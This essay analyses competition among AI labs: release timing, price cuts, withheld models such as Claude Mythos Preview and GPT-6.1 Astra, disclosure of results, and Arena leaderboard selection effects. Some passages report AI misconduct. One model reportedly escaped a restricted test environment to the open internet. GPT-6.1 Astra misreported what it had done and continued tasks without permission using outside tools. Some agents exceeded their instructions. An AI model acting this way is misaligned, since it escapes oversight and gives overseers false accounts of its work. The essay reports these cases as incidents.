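Zhang and colleagues simulate a month-by-month release game between two equal labs, whose research advances at the same steady rate. A release has a fixed cost and brings a lab's product up to the current research frontier. The choice formula divides the customers between the labs. The researchers look for an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither lab would gain by changing its own plan alone. They then compare the outcome with that of a cartel, in which the labs maximise their joint profit, and that of a social planner, who maximises the labs' profits plus the benefit to customers.

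| Cost of a release, as % of annual market revenue | Releases per lab per year | Changes of leader per year | Months from a rival's release to one's own | Cartel: releases per lab per year | Planner: releases per lab per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 to 3 | no equilibrium | – | – | 1.5 to 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 1.3 | 4 |
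| 6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 5 | 1.1 | 4 |

The top three rows look most like the real industry, where the leading developers release four to six times a year. But the study puts the cost of a real release anywhere from a few tenths of a percent to a few percent of annual revenue, and there is no prediction for costs of 1 to 3 percent. In that range, each lab keeps changing its plan in response to the other's, and they never settle. Labs might settle into a stable pattern if they sometimes chose at random, but the simulation includes only plans that fix a definite choice for each situation.

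A cartel would release less often because part of what a lab gains from a release is profit taken from the other lab, so two labs that agreed to slow down would both earn more. The planner would release more often because customers also benefit in ways the labs cannot charge for. Zhang and colleagues derive the ratio between these two effects under their standard pricing assumption. With an outside share of 0.19 and a lab's share of 0.27, it is

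$$\frac{1 - 0.19 - 0.27}{1 - 0.27} = \frac{0.54}{0.73} \approx 0.74$$

For every dollar of customer benefit that a lab fails to capture, it takes about 74 cents of profit from rivals. Because the uncaptured benefit is larger, the labs invest less than a social planner would choose.

That conclusion leaves out accidents and misuse. The cost of a release in the model includes evaluation and safety work, so a lab that skips some of this work saves money and harms nobody in the model. A rough correction, separate from the study's results, is to add an expected harm to the planner's cost of each release but not to the lab's. When a release costs 0.6 percent of annual revenue, competing labs release four times a year. The planner would still choose four releases if harm raised the total cost to 6 percent, so the harm per release would have to exceed 5.4 percent of annual revenue before four became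 too many. In another version the study reports, which gives customers' benefit less weight, the planner chooses only three releases at a total cost of 4 percent, so a harm of 3.4 percent is enough to reverse the conclusion. The finding that labs release too slowly should carry little weight until somebody estimates the expected harm, which is very difficult when most of it would come from rare disasters.

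### The price war of 2026

A lab can also answer a rival by charging less, which doesn't require a better model. Based on estimates by Zhang and colleagues, halving a model's price attracts roughly as many customers as two months of progress at the frontier if buyers are relatively indifferent to price, and as many as five and a half months if buyers are as sensitive to price as the labs' profit margins imply.

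The American labs began cutting prices widely in the summer of 2026. In mid-July, Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* noted that there had not yet been broad price cuts. A month later, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80 percent. Anthropic was advertising Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its flagship, Fable 5. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, after the September cuts described above. Lü's *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新* (吕, 2026) reported that the model cost 90 percent less than its predecessor for requests of up to 100,000 tokens. OpenAI launched a new interface for ChatGPT the same day. Lü concluded that competition was moving from the models themselves to products, agents and sales.

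Most of these moves were still releases. In the OpenRouter data, the price of a given level of capability falls by about 70 percent a year, almost entirely because new models offer more for the money. Labs generally compete on price by launching new models and seldom change the price of one already on sale, so the cut to Luna was unusual.

There is good evidence that many buyers do not need the top-ranked model. The investor Tomasz Tunguz found that models scoring more than 10 percent below the week's best handled 84 percent of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026), he calculated that the six models that carried most of the volume in one August week cost about 50 cents per million tokens, against $20 for Fable 5. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that frontier models' share of American businesses' tokens fell from a peak of 53 percent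 in August to 45 percent in September, as some companies made cheaper models the default for their staff. The average price businesses paid had dropped 41 percent since March.

Token counts understate how much the best models earn. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic handled only about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but took roughly half of the spending. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The median firm in the top 1 percent of spenders paid $10,200 per employee in October, 9 percent more than the month before, while the typical firm paid about $16. A lab can lose most ordinary users to cheaper models and still have a strong reason to win back the few customers who want the best model.

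Customers may also be getting tired of launches. Tunguz counted about two new models every three days from the large labs and expects each new leader to attract fewer customers than the last. In the November 2026 TMTPost column *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*, Xia Qi calls this "release inflation" and argues that launches have become a routine target for staff while users notice the improvements less and less. By then, Google had released Gemini 4 models called Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon in about two months.

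Xia offers anecdotes rather than a survey, but the OpenRouter data show slight signs of the same change. Zhang and colleagues estimate that $\theta$, the weight buyers give to capability, was 3.19 before May 2025 and 2.56 afterwards. This reduces the incentive only slightly. With the lower value, a lead of 0.3 units would raise a lab's share from 0.27 to 0.44, instead of to the 0.46 given above.

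### Press attention, recruits and investors

Press attention is the most plausible reason labs sometimes care about hours or minutes, since lost revenue only explains replies within weeks. Anthropic reportedly brought forward its launch of Claude Opus 4.6 by 15 minutes, which is too short for a customer to switch suppliers but long enough for a journalist to write the first headline. Attention can also hurt a lab. According to TMTPost, the AI researcher Matt Shumer wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was basically unusable eight minutes after its release in November 2026. Nobody knows how much coverage a launch loses when a rival launches on the same day, and there may be little to lose when a new model comes out every day or two.

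Hiring is a weaker explanation for haste, because what good researchers bring to a lab lasts much longer than a single model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a lab carries into its later models, through its data, methods and infrastructure, loses 40 to 50 percent of its value in a year, compared with 96 percent for a model version. Launching two weeks late therefore hardly changes the long-term prospects a lab can offer a recruit.

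Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) described business adoption as a key metric for investors as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. After a well-received launch, a lab can seek funding on better terms. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot was reportedly planning a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, as Taboga notes. But a company must begin preparing for a listing long before that, so Moonshot may have timed the launch to suit the listing.

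OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra three days before Anthropic's shares began trading. In a column, Xia interprets the date, and the low cost per task that OpenAI advertised, as a message to investors that OpenAI's losses would shrink. Xia also reports a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI had stopped a previous version in October over safety and alignment problems and spent a month retraining it. If OpenAI hoped to spoil the listing, there is little sign that it succeeded, since Anthropic's shares opened 17 percent above their issue price.

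The only real measurements come from share prices. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, AI-exposed shares outperformed by about 1.1 percent over three trading days around frontier releases, compared with 0.3 percent around other developers' releases. An industry-wide gain like this could still include losses for the lab's direct competitors.

The best evidence of harm to competitors comes from the release of Kimi K3, which performed close to the frontier. Taboga compared closing prices on 15 and 17 July 2026. Zhipu and MiniMax, two listed Chinese labs that depend mainly on selling models, fell 35 and 17 percent. Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models but also have other large businesses, fell about 1 percent each. Thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges fell 5 percent for OpenAI and 2 percent for Anthropic. Taboga does not attribute these falls to the launch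 alone, since the same days brought company earnings, a drop in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. But those events cannot easily explain why Zhipu and MiniMax fell so much further than Alibaba and Tencent. A lab that can lose a third of its value in two days has a reason to reassure investors quickly, even if few customers have left yet. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026, so there have been too few launches to make the same comparison for a leading American lab.

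## Models held back, and results announced from them

A lab can influence its rivals with a model it does not sell. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said the public could not use it. In September OpenAI announced that a model stronger than its newest product had proved one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Both labs were holding back a model. Every frontier lab does this for a few weeks before each launch to test the finished model, but testing does not explain a longer wait.

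### Why labs hold models back

A lab may hold back a model that it considers dangerous, either because criminals could use it or because it does things its users did not ask for. It may lack the chips to serve the model, since a very large model needs more chips for each answer and the lab would have to take them from products that already sell. The model may be unfinished. Or the lab may be keeping a finished model in reserve so that it can respond to a rival's launch within days.

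| Reason | Evidence that would support it | Who usually has this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Tests find a harmful skill or habit, and the lab releases the model once it has safeguards | The lab, sometimes outside testers |
| Cost of serving | The lab releases the model once it has more chips or a cheaper version | The lab; customers see only prices and outages |
| Unfinished work | The model does worse than its predecessor on some tests, and the lab trains it further | The lab |
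| An answer for a rival | The model passed its last test weeks before the launch, which then came within days of a rival's | The lab |

Most evidence that a lab held a model back to answer a rival stays inside the lab. To show that a lab did this, outsiders would need to know when the model passed its last test, and only a leak or a lawsuit is likely to reveal that. Labs are unlikely to hold models back this way for long, though, because models lose their commercial value quickly.

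The reasons for holding back a model also overlap, and labs have an incentive to emphasise danger over a shortage of chips, because danger makes the model sound powerful and a shortage makes the company sound badly run. Governments sometimes influence the decision too. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 for some weeks in the summer of 2026 after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

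A lab that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally. In its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data. Such use offsets some of what the lab loses in sales by holding the model back.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Before giving staff wide access, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, which it had not done with earlier models. The public learned of the model a month later from *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), which drew on a draft announcement that Anthropic had accidentally left in a searchable data store. In the draft, Anthropic warned that the model was far ahead of any other at cyberattacks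 and proposed giving defenders access first.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), Anthropic also described the model in the draft as "very expensive for us to serve" and wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. A company gains little by telling customers this, so the passage is fairly good evidence that cost was part of the reason for holding the model back.

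Anthropic gave a different emphasis when it announced the model on 7 April. Its *System Card* (2026) attributed the restriction "largely" to the model's ability to find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, and said that the company's safety framework had not required the restriction. Outsiders therefore had no published rule to check the decision against.

Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, joined as launch partners, and more than 40 others received access. Their terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in free usage and prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Landolt and colleagues formally model this kind of sequenced access. The programme also gave Google, a direct competitor, a chance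 to see what the model could do.

The best independent evidence of danger is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

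The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on the first network could easily be chance, but finishing the second at all is harder to attribute to chance. Anthropic was evidently still improving the model a month after announcing it, so unfinished work may have contributed to the delay too.

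Mozilla reported that version 150 of its Firefox browser included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Its earlier work with Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, according to *The zero-days are numbered*. But *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives equal credit to the new model and to better tools for directing the models, testing suspected vulnerabilities and discarding false reports. To separate the two effects, Mozilla would have to run both models with the same tools on the same code.

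Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Attackers usually need to combine flaws to take over the browser, even highly rated ones, because Firefox has several layers of protection. Mozilla found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. The model's advantage was speed and volume. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025.

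### Whether the restriction was marketing

Soon after the launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the restriction "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026) and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. In a later post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details.

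Anthropic has since conceded part of this. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) put the total at more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity and said that checking, disclosing and patching them was now the bottleneck. Some secrecy is normal in security work. Mozilla, for example, usually keeps detailed bug reports private for months after a fix because many users update late. Anthropic therefore had a legitimate reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but critics could not check its claims without those details.

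Others suspected that the reason was a shortage of computing power. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that this suspicion had grown as Anthropic's services became less reliable. The company maintained that its only motive was safety, although its own system card had attributed the decision "largely" to safety rather than entirely.

AI researcher David Bau defended Anthropic in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026). He contrasts the restriction with OpenAI's refusal to publish GPT-2 in 2019, which he thinks required no sacrifice from OpenAI. Anthropic had seen the danger in its own lab, where the model had escaped a restricted test environment and reached the open internet. It was also giving up sales in a market where it competed fiercely with OpenAI.

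The lost sales are weaker evidence than Bau suggests. A lab gives up less by withholding a poor model than by withholding a good one. Spence's condition requires the lab with the good model to give up less, so a lab with a poor model could also announce that its model was too dangerous to sell. Bau's argument works only for someone who already believes that the model was good. The AI Security Institute's tests and Mozilla's fixes are better evidence that it was, because a weak model could not have produced those results.

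Anthropic's next release helps to separate danger from cost as reasons for holding a model back. About two months after the announcement, Anthropic released the next version of the model in two configurations. It said Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in the same way. Both are the same underlying model, so they should cost about the same to run. Cost therefore cannot explain why anyone can buy Fable 5.2 while only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2.

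That doesn't settle what mattered most in April, when the model was more expensive. Mythos 5.2 sells for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. General release came after Anthropic had built safeguards, which fits the danger explanation, but by then Anthropic had also had time to reduce its costs. The timing raises further doubt, because Fable 5 was released within weeks of Anthropic writing, on 2 June, that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other lab had yet developed the safeguards that general release would need. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* mentions this short gap and sympathizes with those who consider the warnings marketing.

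Danger is still the best supported of the four reasons for holding the model back, and cost probably contributed. The idea that the lab was saving the model to answer a rival fits the evidence least well, since a lab that wanted to surprise a competitor would not announce the model and give Google access to it.

### OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called this a delay, whereas *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (AFP, 2026) called it a cancellation. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), which broke the story in the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had aimed for an October debut and would now concentrate on making later models safer. GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its tests, never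 went on sale. Customers waited about a month for a new Astra, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes by using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Jain linked the problem to an improvement in the model's persistence in completing tasks.

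A model that misreports its own actions, as in this case, is both a risk and an unfinished product. OpenAI's response, more safety work on later models, is consistent with either problem. In August the company had slowed the release of the original GPT-6 Astra for a different reason. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, so it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

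OpenAI had reason to look responsible when it made its announcement, which came a day before its developer conference and a White House meeting on AI with the president. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models because some AI agents had exceeded their instructions. But OpenAI gave up a launch that it had scheduled for the following weeks, and it said the model deceived its users more than the last one did, which does not attract customers the way calling a model too powerful does. Outsiders have less evidence here than they have for Mythos Preview, because what they know about the test results comes from OpenAI.

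### Results from models that nobody can buy

A lab can publish a model's results without releasing the model. OpenAI did this with o3's benchmark scores in December 2024, and mathematics has since become the main field for such announcements. On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced on X that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. Three former medallists marked the answers for OpenAI, and the company did not plan to release a model of that strength for several months.

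Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for an advanced version of Gemini. The contest's coordinators had marked its answers, which made the result more credible than OpenAI's, though OpenAI got the first headlines. Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab, said it had waited because the organisers had asked AI companies to let the students celebrate first. On 1 August Google released a faster variant of the model to subscribers, which it rated at bronze-medal standard. It gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians.

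The problems were new, so neither model could have memorised the answers. Each lab could conclude that the other had a very strong private reasoning model, but neither could see how much computing the other had used. The mathematician Terence Tao made this point in a post that weekend. He imagined a national team that gets days for each problem, works together, submits only its best answer and quietly withdraws if it has no good answer. Students who could not win a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold under these conditions, so he advised against comparing results unless someone had fixed the test conditions in advance.

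By September 2026, labs were announcing results on problems that no human had solved. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday and revealed the following Tuesday that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The announcement worked partly like the preannouncements that Farrell and Saloner studied, because customers learned from it that something better than Astra existed, but it came with evidence, which a software company's promised release date does not.

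OpenAI followed this on 6 October with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. A rival can learn more from that rate than from a list of successes, because it also reflects the failures. But the rate depends on how hard the chosen problems were and how long the model worked on each, which can vary greatly even with a single prompt.

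According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Lean is a programming language in which the author writes out every step of a proof and the computer verifies that each step follows from the ones before. A reader then only needs to confirm that the opening statement matches the theorem. Mathematicians have to check the other 400 or so papers by reading them.

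On 23 November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums over every way of picking one number from each row and column. The determinant gives half the terms a minus sign, which lets many terms cancel and makes it quick to compute. The permanent has no minus signs, and the proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute it in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the table's size. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that both proofs have Lean versions. Lance Fortnow (November 2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, calls the result the year's most important in computational complexity so far.

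A proof that Lean has checked settles that the theorem is true. It leaves open how much the proof cost and how many attempts failed. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

A model that proves a theorem in 30 percent of attempts needs 9 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one proof, while a model that succeeds in 1 percent needs about 300. In both cases Lean can automatically identify the correct attempt, and the lab can publish the same theorem. If each attempt costs the same, the weaker model costs over thirty times as much to use. That difference matters greatly to customers, but they can't see it in the finished proof. A new theorem is therefore good evidence that a lab can reach a certain level, but it gives little indication of how cheaply the lab can do so.

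### The unravelling argument

If strong labs can prove their strength, a lab that announces nothing might seem to be admitting weakness. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, made this argument about sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it or keep quiet, but cannot lie.

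Suppose labs' private models have strengths spread evenly from 0 to 100, and rivals assume that a silent lab's model is average, at 50. Every lab above 50 then does better by publishing its results. Only labs below 50 stay silent, so rivals lower their estimate of a silent lab's model to 25, which gives every lab between 25 and 50 a reason to publish. The estimate falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the weakest lab has nothing to gain from publishing.

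The argument assumes that rivals know a lab has something to disclose. Frontier labs always have a newer model in training, so rivals can be fairly confident of that, but they cannot know whether it has produced a result worth publishing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that such doubt stops the unravelling early. In the example, let each lab have a checkable result with probability $p$, whatever its strength. Rivals' estimate for a silent lab, $t$, is then an average over labs with nothing to show and labs that are hiding a result below $t$:

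$$t = \frac{(1-p)\cdot 50 + p\cdot\frac{t}{100}\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-p) + p\cdot\frac{t}{100}}$$

Even if 90 percent of labs have a result, the threshold $t$ is 24, so labs with results below 24 can keep quiet and let others assume they had nothing to publish.

A lab's evidence must also be impossible to fake. A Lean proof meets this requirement almost perfectly, but a claim to have found 10,000 software flaws does not while the details are secret, as Schneier's complaint illustrates.

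The argument fails more seriously in assuming that disclosure costs nothing. A published result can reveal a method that competitors would like to copy, or prompt them to speed up their own work. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) adds a fixed cost to the model. If publishing costs $c$ on the same 0-to-100 scale, a lab of strength $x$ is at the threshold for publishing when $x - c$ equals $x/2$, the average strength of the labs below it. The threshold is therefore $2c$, so with a cost of 20, all labs below 40 stay silent.

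Danger changes the result in another way, because it can silence the strongest labs. Suppose that labs above 80 never publish, whatever rivals conclude, because their best results would help attackers. Silence now comes from weak labs up to some strength $S$ and from the 20 points at the top, whose average is 90:

$$S = \frac{S\cdot\frac{S}{2} + 20\cdot 90}{S + 20}$$

The solution is about 43, so rivals estimate a silent lab's strength at about 43 even if it is really 20, because they cannot distinguish it from a lab that is hiding something formidable. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to cyberattack skills, where a responsible lab would often keep its most impressive demonstrations private.

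Finally, the argument depends on every lab wanting to look as strong as possible, which was doubtful by 2026. According to Anthropic's announcements, the US government suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an export control directive and later lifted the controls on Mythos 5. A lab that expects such intervention may want regulators to underestimate it, even if it would like to impress investors and recruits, but all of them can read what it publishes.

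The premises hold best in mathematics, where results are easy to check and mostly harmless. OpenAI released its proof of VP ≠ VNP on the same day as Anthropic. If OpenAI had already finished its proof, this is what unravelling would look like, because once Anthropic had published, silence would have suggested that OpenAI couldn't prove the result. But mathematicians give most of the credit to whoever publishes first, so a lab with a finished proof would have hurried anyway. If OpenAI finished only after seeing Anthropic's proof, its proof is weaker evidence of the lab's strength, because a proof is much easier to find once someone has shown that one exists.

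## Choosing the best of many privately tested variants

An Arena score is an estimate from a sample of votes, so it always contains some luck. A lab that tests many variants in private and publishes only the highest score will usually publish one that luck has raised. This best-of-N selection can move a lab up the leaderboard even if none of its variants is better than the others. Proofs checked by Lean don't have this problem, because a checked proof is correct no matter how many attempts failed before it.

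### Why the highest of several scores is too high

During private testing, Arena chooses each variant's opponents, so the lab cannot pick weak ones. Once a variant has enough votes (currently at least 1,000), Arena privately tells the lab the variant's score and removes the variant from the site. The lab then releases the variant with the highest score, and the others never appear on the leaderboard.

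Suppose a lab tests two equally good variants, and each score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A single score is right on average. The higher score is too low only if both are, which happens one time in four, so on average it is $0.75 \times 10 - 0.25 \times 10 = 5$ points too high. Each extra variant gives the lab another chance of getting a score that is too high.

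Real errors follow a bell curve more closely than a coin toss. If $N$ equally good variants have a true rating of $R$, and each score has a standard error of $\sigma$ (the typical size of its error), the expected value of the highest score is

$$R + c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.54 for 10 variants and 2.00 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 10 variants therefore looks about 15 points better than it is, and the best of 27 about 20 points better.

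The standard error depends on the number of votes. Between evenly matched models, one rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.144 percentage points. A win rate measured over $n$ votes has a standard error of $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points, and dividing the second number by the first gives

$$\sigma \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A standard error of 10 points therefore corresponds to about 1,200 votes, and 3,000 votes reduce it to 6.3 points. The formula is only a rough guide because it ignores ties and uncertainty about the opponents' ratings.

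| Variants tested | $c_N$ | Expected excess with 1,200 votes each | Expected excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points | 14 points |

Most of the excess comes from the first few variants. With 1,200 votes per variant, going from 1 variant to 10 adds 15 points, and going from 10 to 50 adds only 7 more. A false lead of 20 points can decide which of two close rivals ranks first on the leaderboard, even though users would hardly notice such a difference.

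### Luck and real improvement

The variants in the table are equally good, so the whole excess is luck. In practice a lab's variants differ, and testing helps the lab find the one voters like best. The gain from finding a better variant is real, at least on the Arena, and more votes will not remove it.

Suppose the variants' true ratings vary around the family's average with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The highest score then exceeds that average by

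$$c_N\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

on average, and a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the excess is real. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 10 points, the best of 27 variants scores about 28 points above the average, of which 14 are real and 14 are luck. If $\tau$ is 20, it scores about 45 points above the average, of which 36 are real and only 9 are luck. The luck shrinks because a truly better variant is more likely to win when the differences are large.

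A large jump in score from private testing can reflect real improvement as well as luck, so it is not in itself evidence of a misleading score. Testing the chosen variant again with new votes can separate the two, because the part due to luck will, on average, disappear.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the main investigation of private testing. It combines several Arena datasets covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. It also draws on about 5,800 battles that the researchers collected from the live site between January and March 2025 to see which unreleased models were running there.

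Both sides of the dispute had something to gain. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a company that sells language models in competition with Google and OpenAI. They began the study after noticing that Cohere's open-weight model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in too few battles, and they disclose this in the paper. Arena needs the large labs to supply the models that attract visitors, and it refers to its "customers" in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Its reputation also depends on people trusting the ranking.

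Singh and colleagues found 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. They also found 10 private Google variants on the main leaderboard between January and March. Meta then published a score for one model. That model ranked second, but it was not the version people could download. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs and concluded that Arena had told only some providers about private testing.

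Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It said that in 2025 it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Arena also promised to "explicitly state" in a future version that all providers may test multiple variants, which comes close to admitting that the existing policy was unclear on this central point.

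The first version of Singh and colleagues' paper included a simulation of how much labs gain from private testing. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the researchers had drawn scores from a bell curve whose width they chose themselves, so the result depended entirely on that choice. In the revised paper, they simulate battles and calculate Bradley-Terry ratings from them. The main text now reports that testing 20 variants raises the highest score by about 50 points, but a summary box in the same version still gives about 100 points for only 10 variants. The two figures cannot both be right under the same assumptions, and the paper describes the method only for the smaller one.

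Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data and submitting identical models. It found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, compared with 14 points for the same case in the table above.

A later estimate comes from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). Messing repeatedly resampled 4,676 Arena battles to see how much the scores varied by chance. With a median of 163 votes per model, the best of 27 variants gained 45 points. Messing projects that the gain would fall to 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median at launch on the live leaderboard. Scaled to 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the gain is about 12 points, almost the same as Arena's estimate. Messing was not a party to the dispute but has ties to companies on the leaderboard, having worked at Facebook and accepted a job at Google DeepMind.

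The estimates of 11 and 50 points differ largely because they measure different things. Arena's models were identical, so they could gain only from luck. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the variants' scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points, several times the random error left after 3,000 votes. Unless the simulated variants had very few votes, most of the 50 points must come from real differences between them. Arena makes this objection in its note, adding that helping a lab find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

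Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site. In March 2025, without telling Arena, they submitted the same checkpoint of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model that can read images, under two codenames. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena answered that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. The intervals extend about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of just under 11 points for each score. With errors of that size, the scores of two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But Singh and colleagues never argued that the copies differed. A lab that could publish only the score of 1069 would have gained four places from noise alone, even though the intervals overlap.

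They then tested two variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which Cohere had considered strong candidates for release. The variants scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring variant. But this is a single pair, and the researchers describe the scores as the extreme ends of what the two models obtained, so a typical gap may be smaller.

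A lab that tests more variants also sees more of the visitors' prompts. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7 percent. Another 41 fully open-source models, whose developers also publish more of what went into them, received 8.9 percent.

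Arena objected to an earlier figure of 8.8 percent for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9 percent. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since the open-weight and open-source shares in the revised paper add up to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's number. Neither total changes the finding that two companies received about as much data as all the open models combined.

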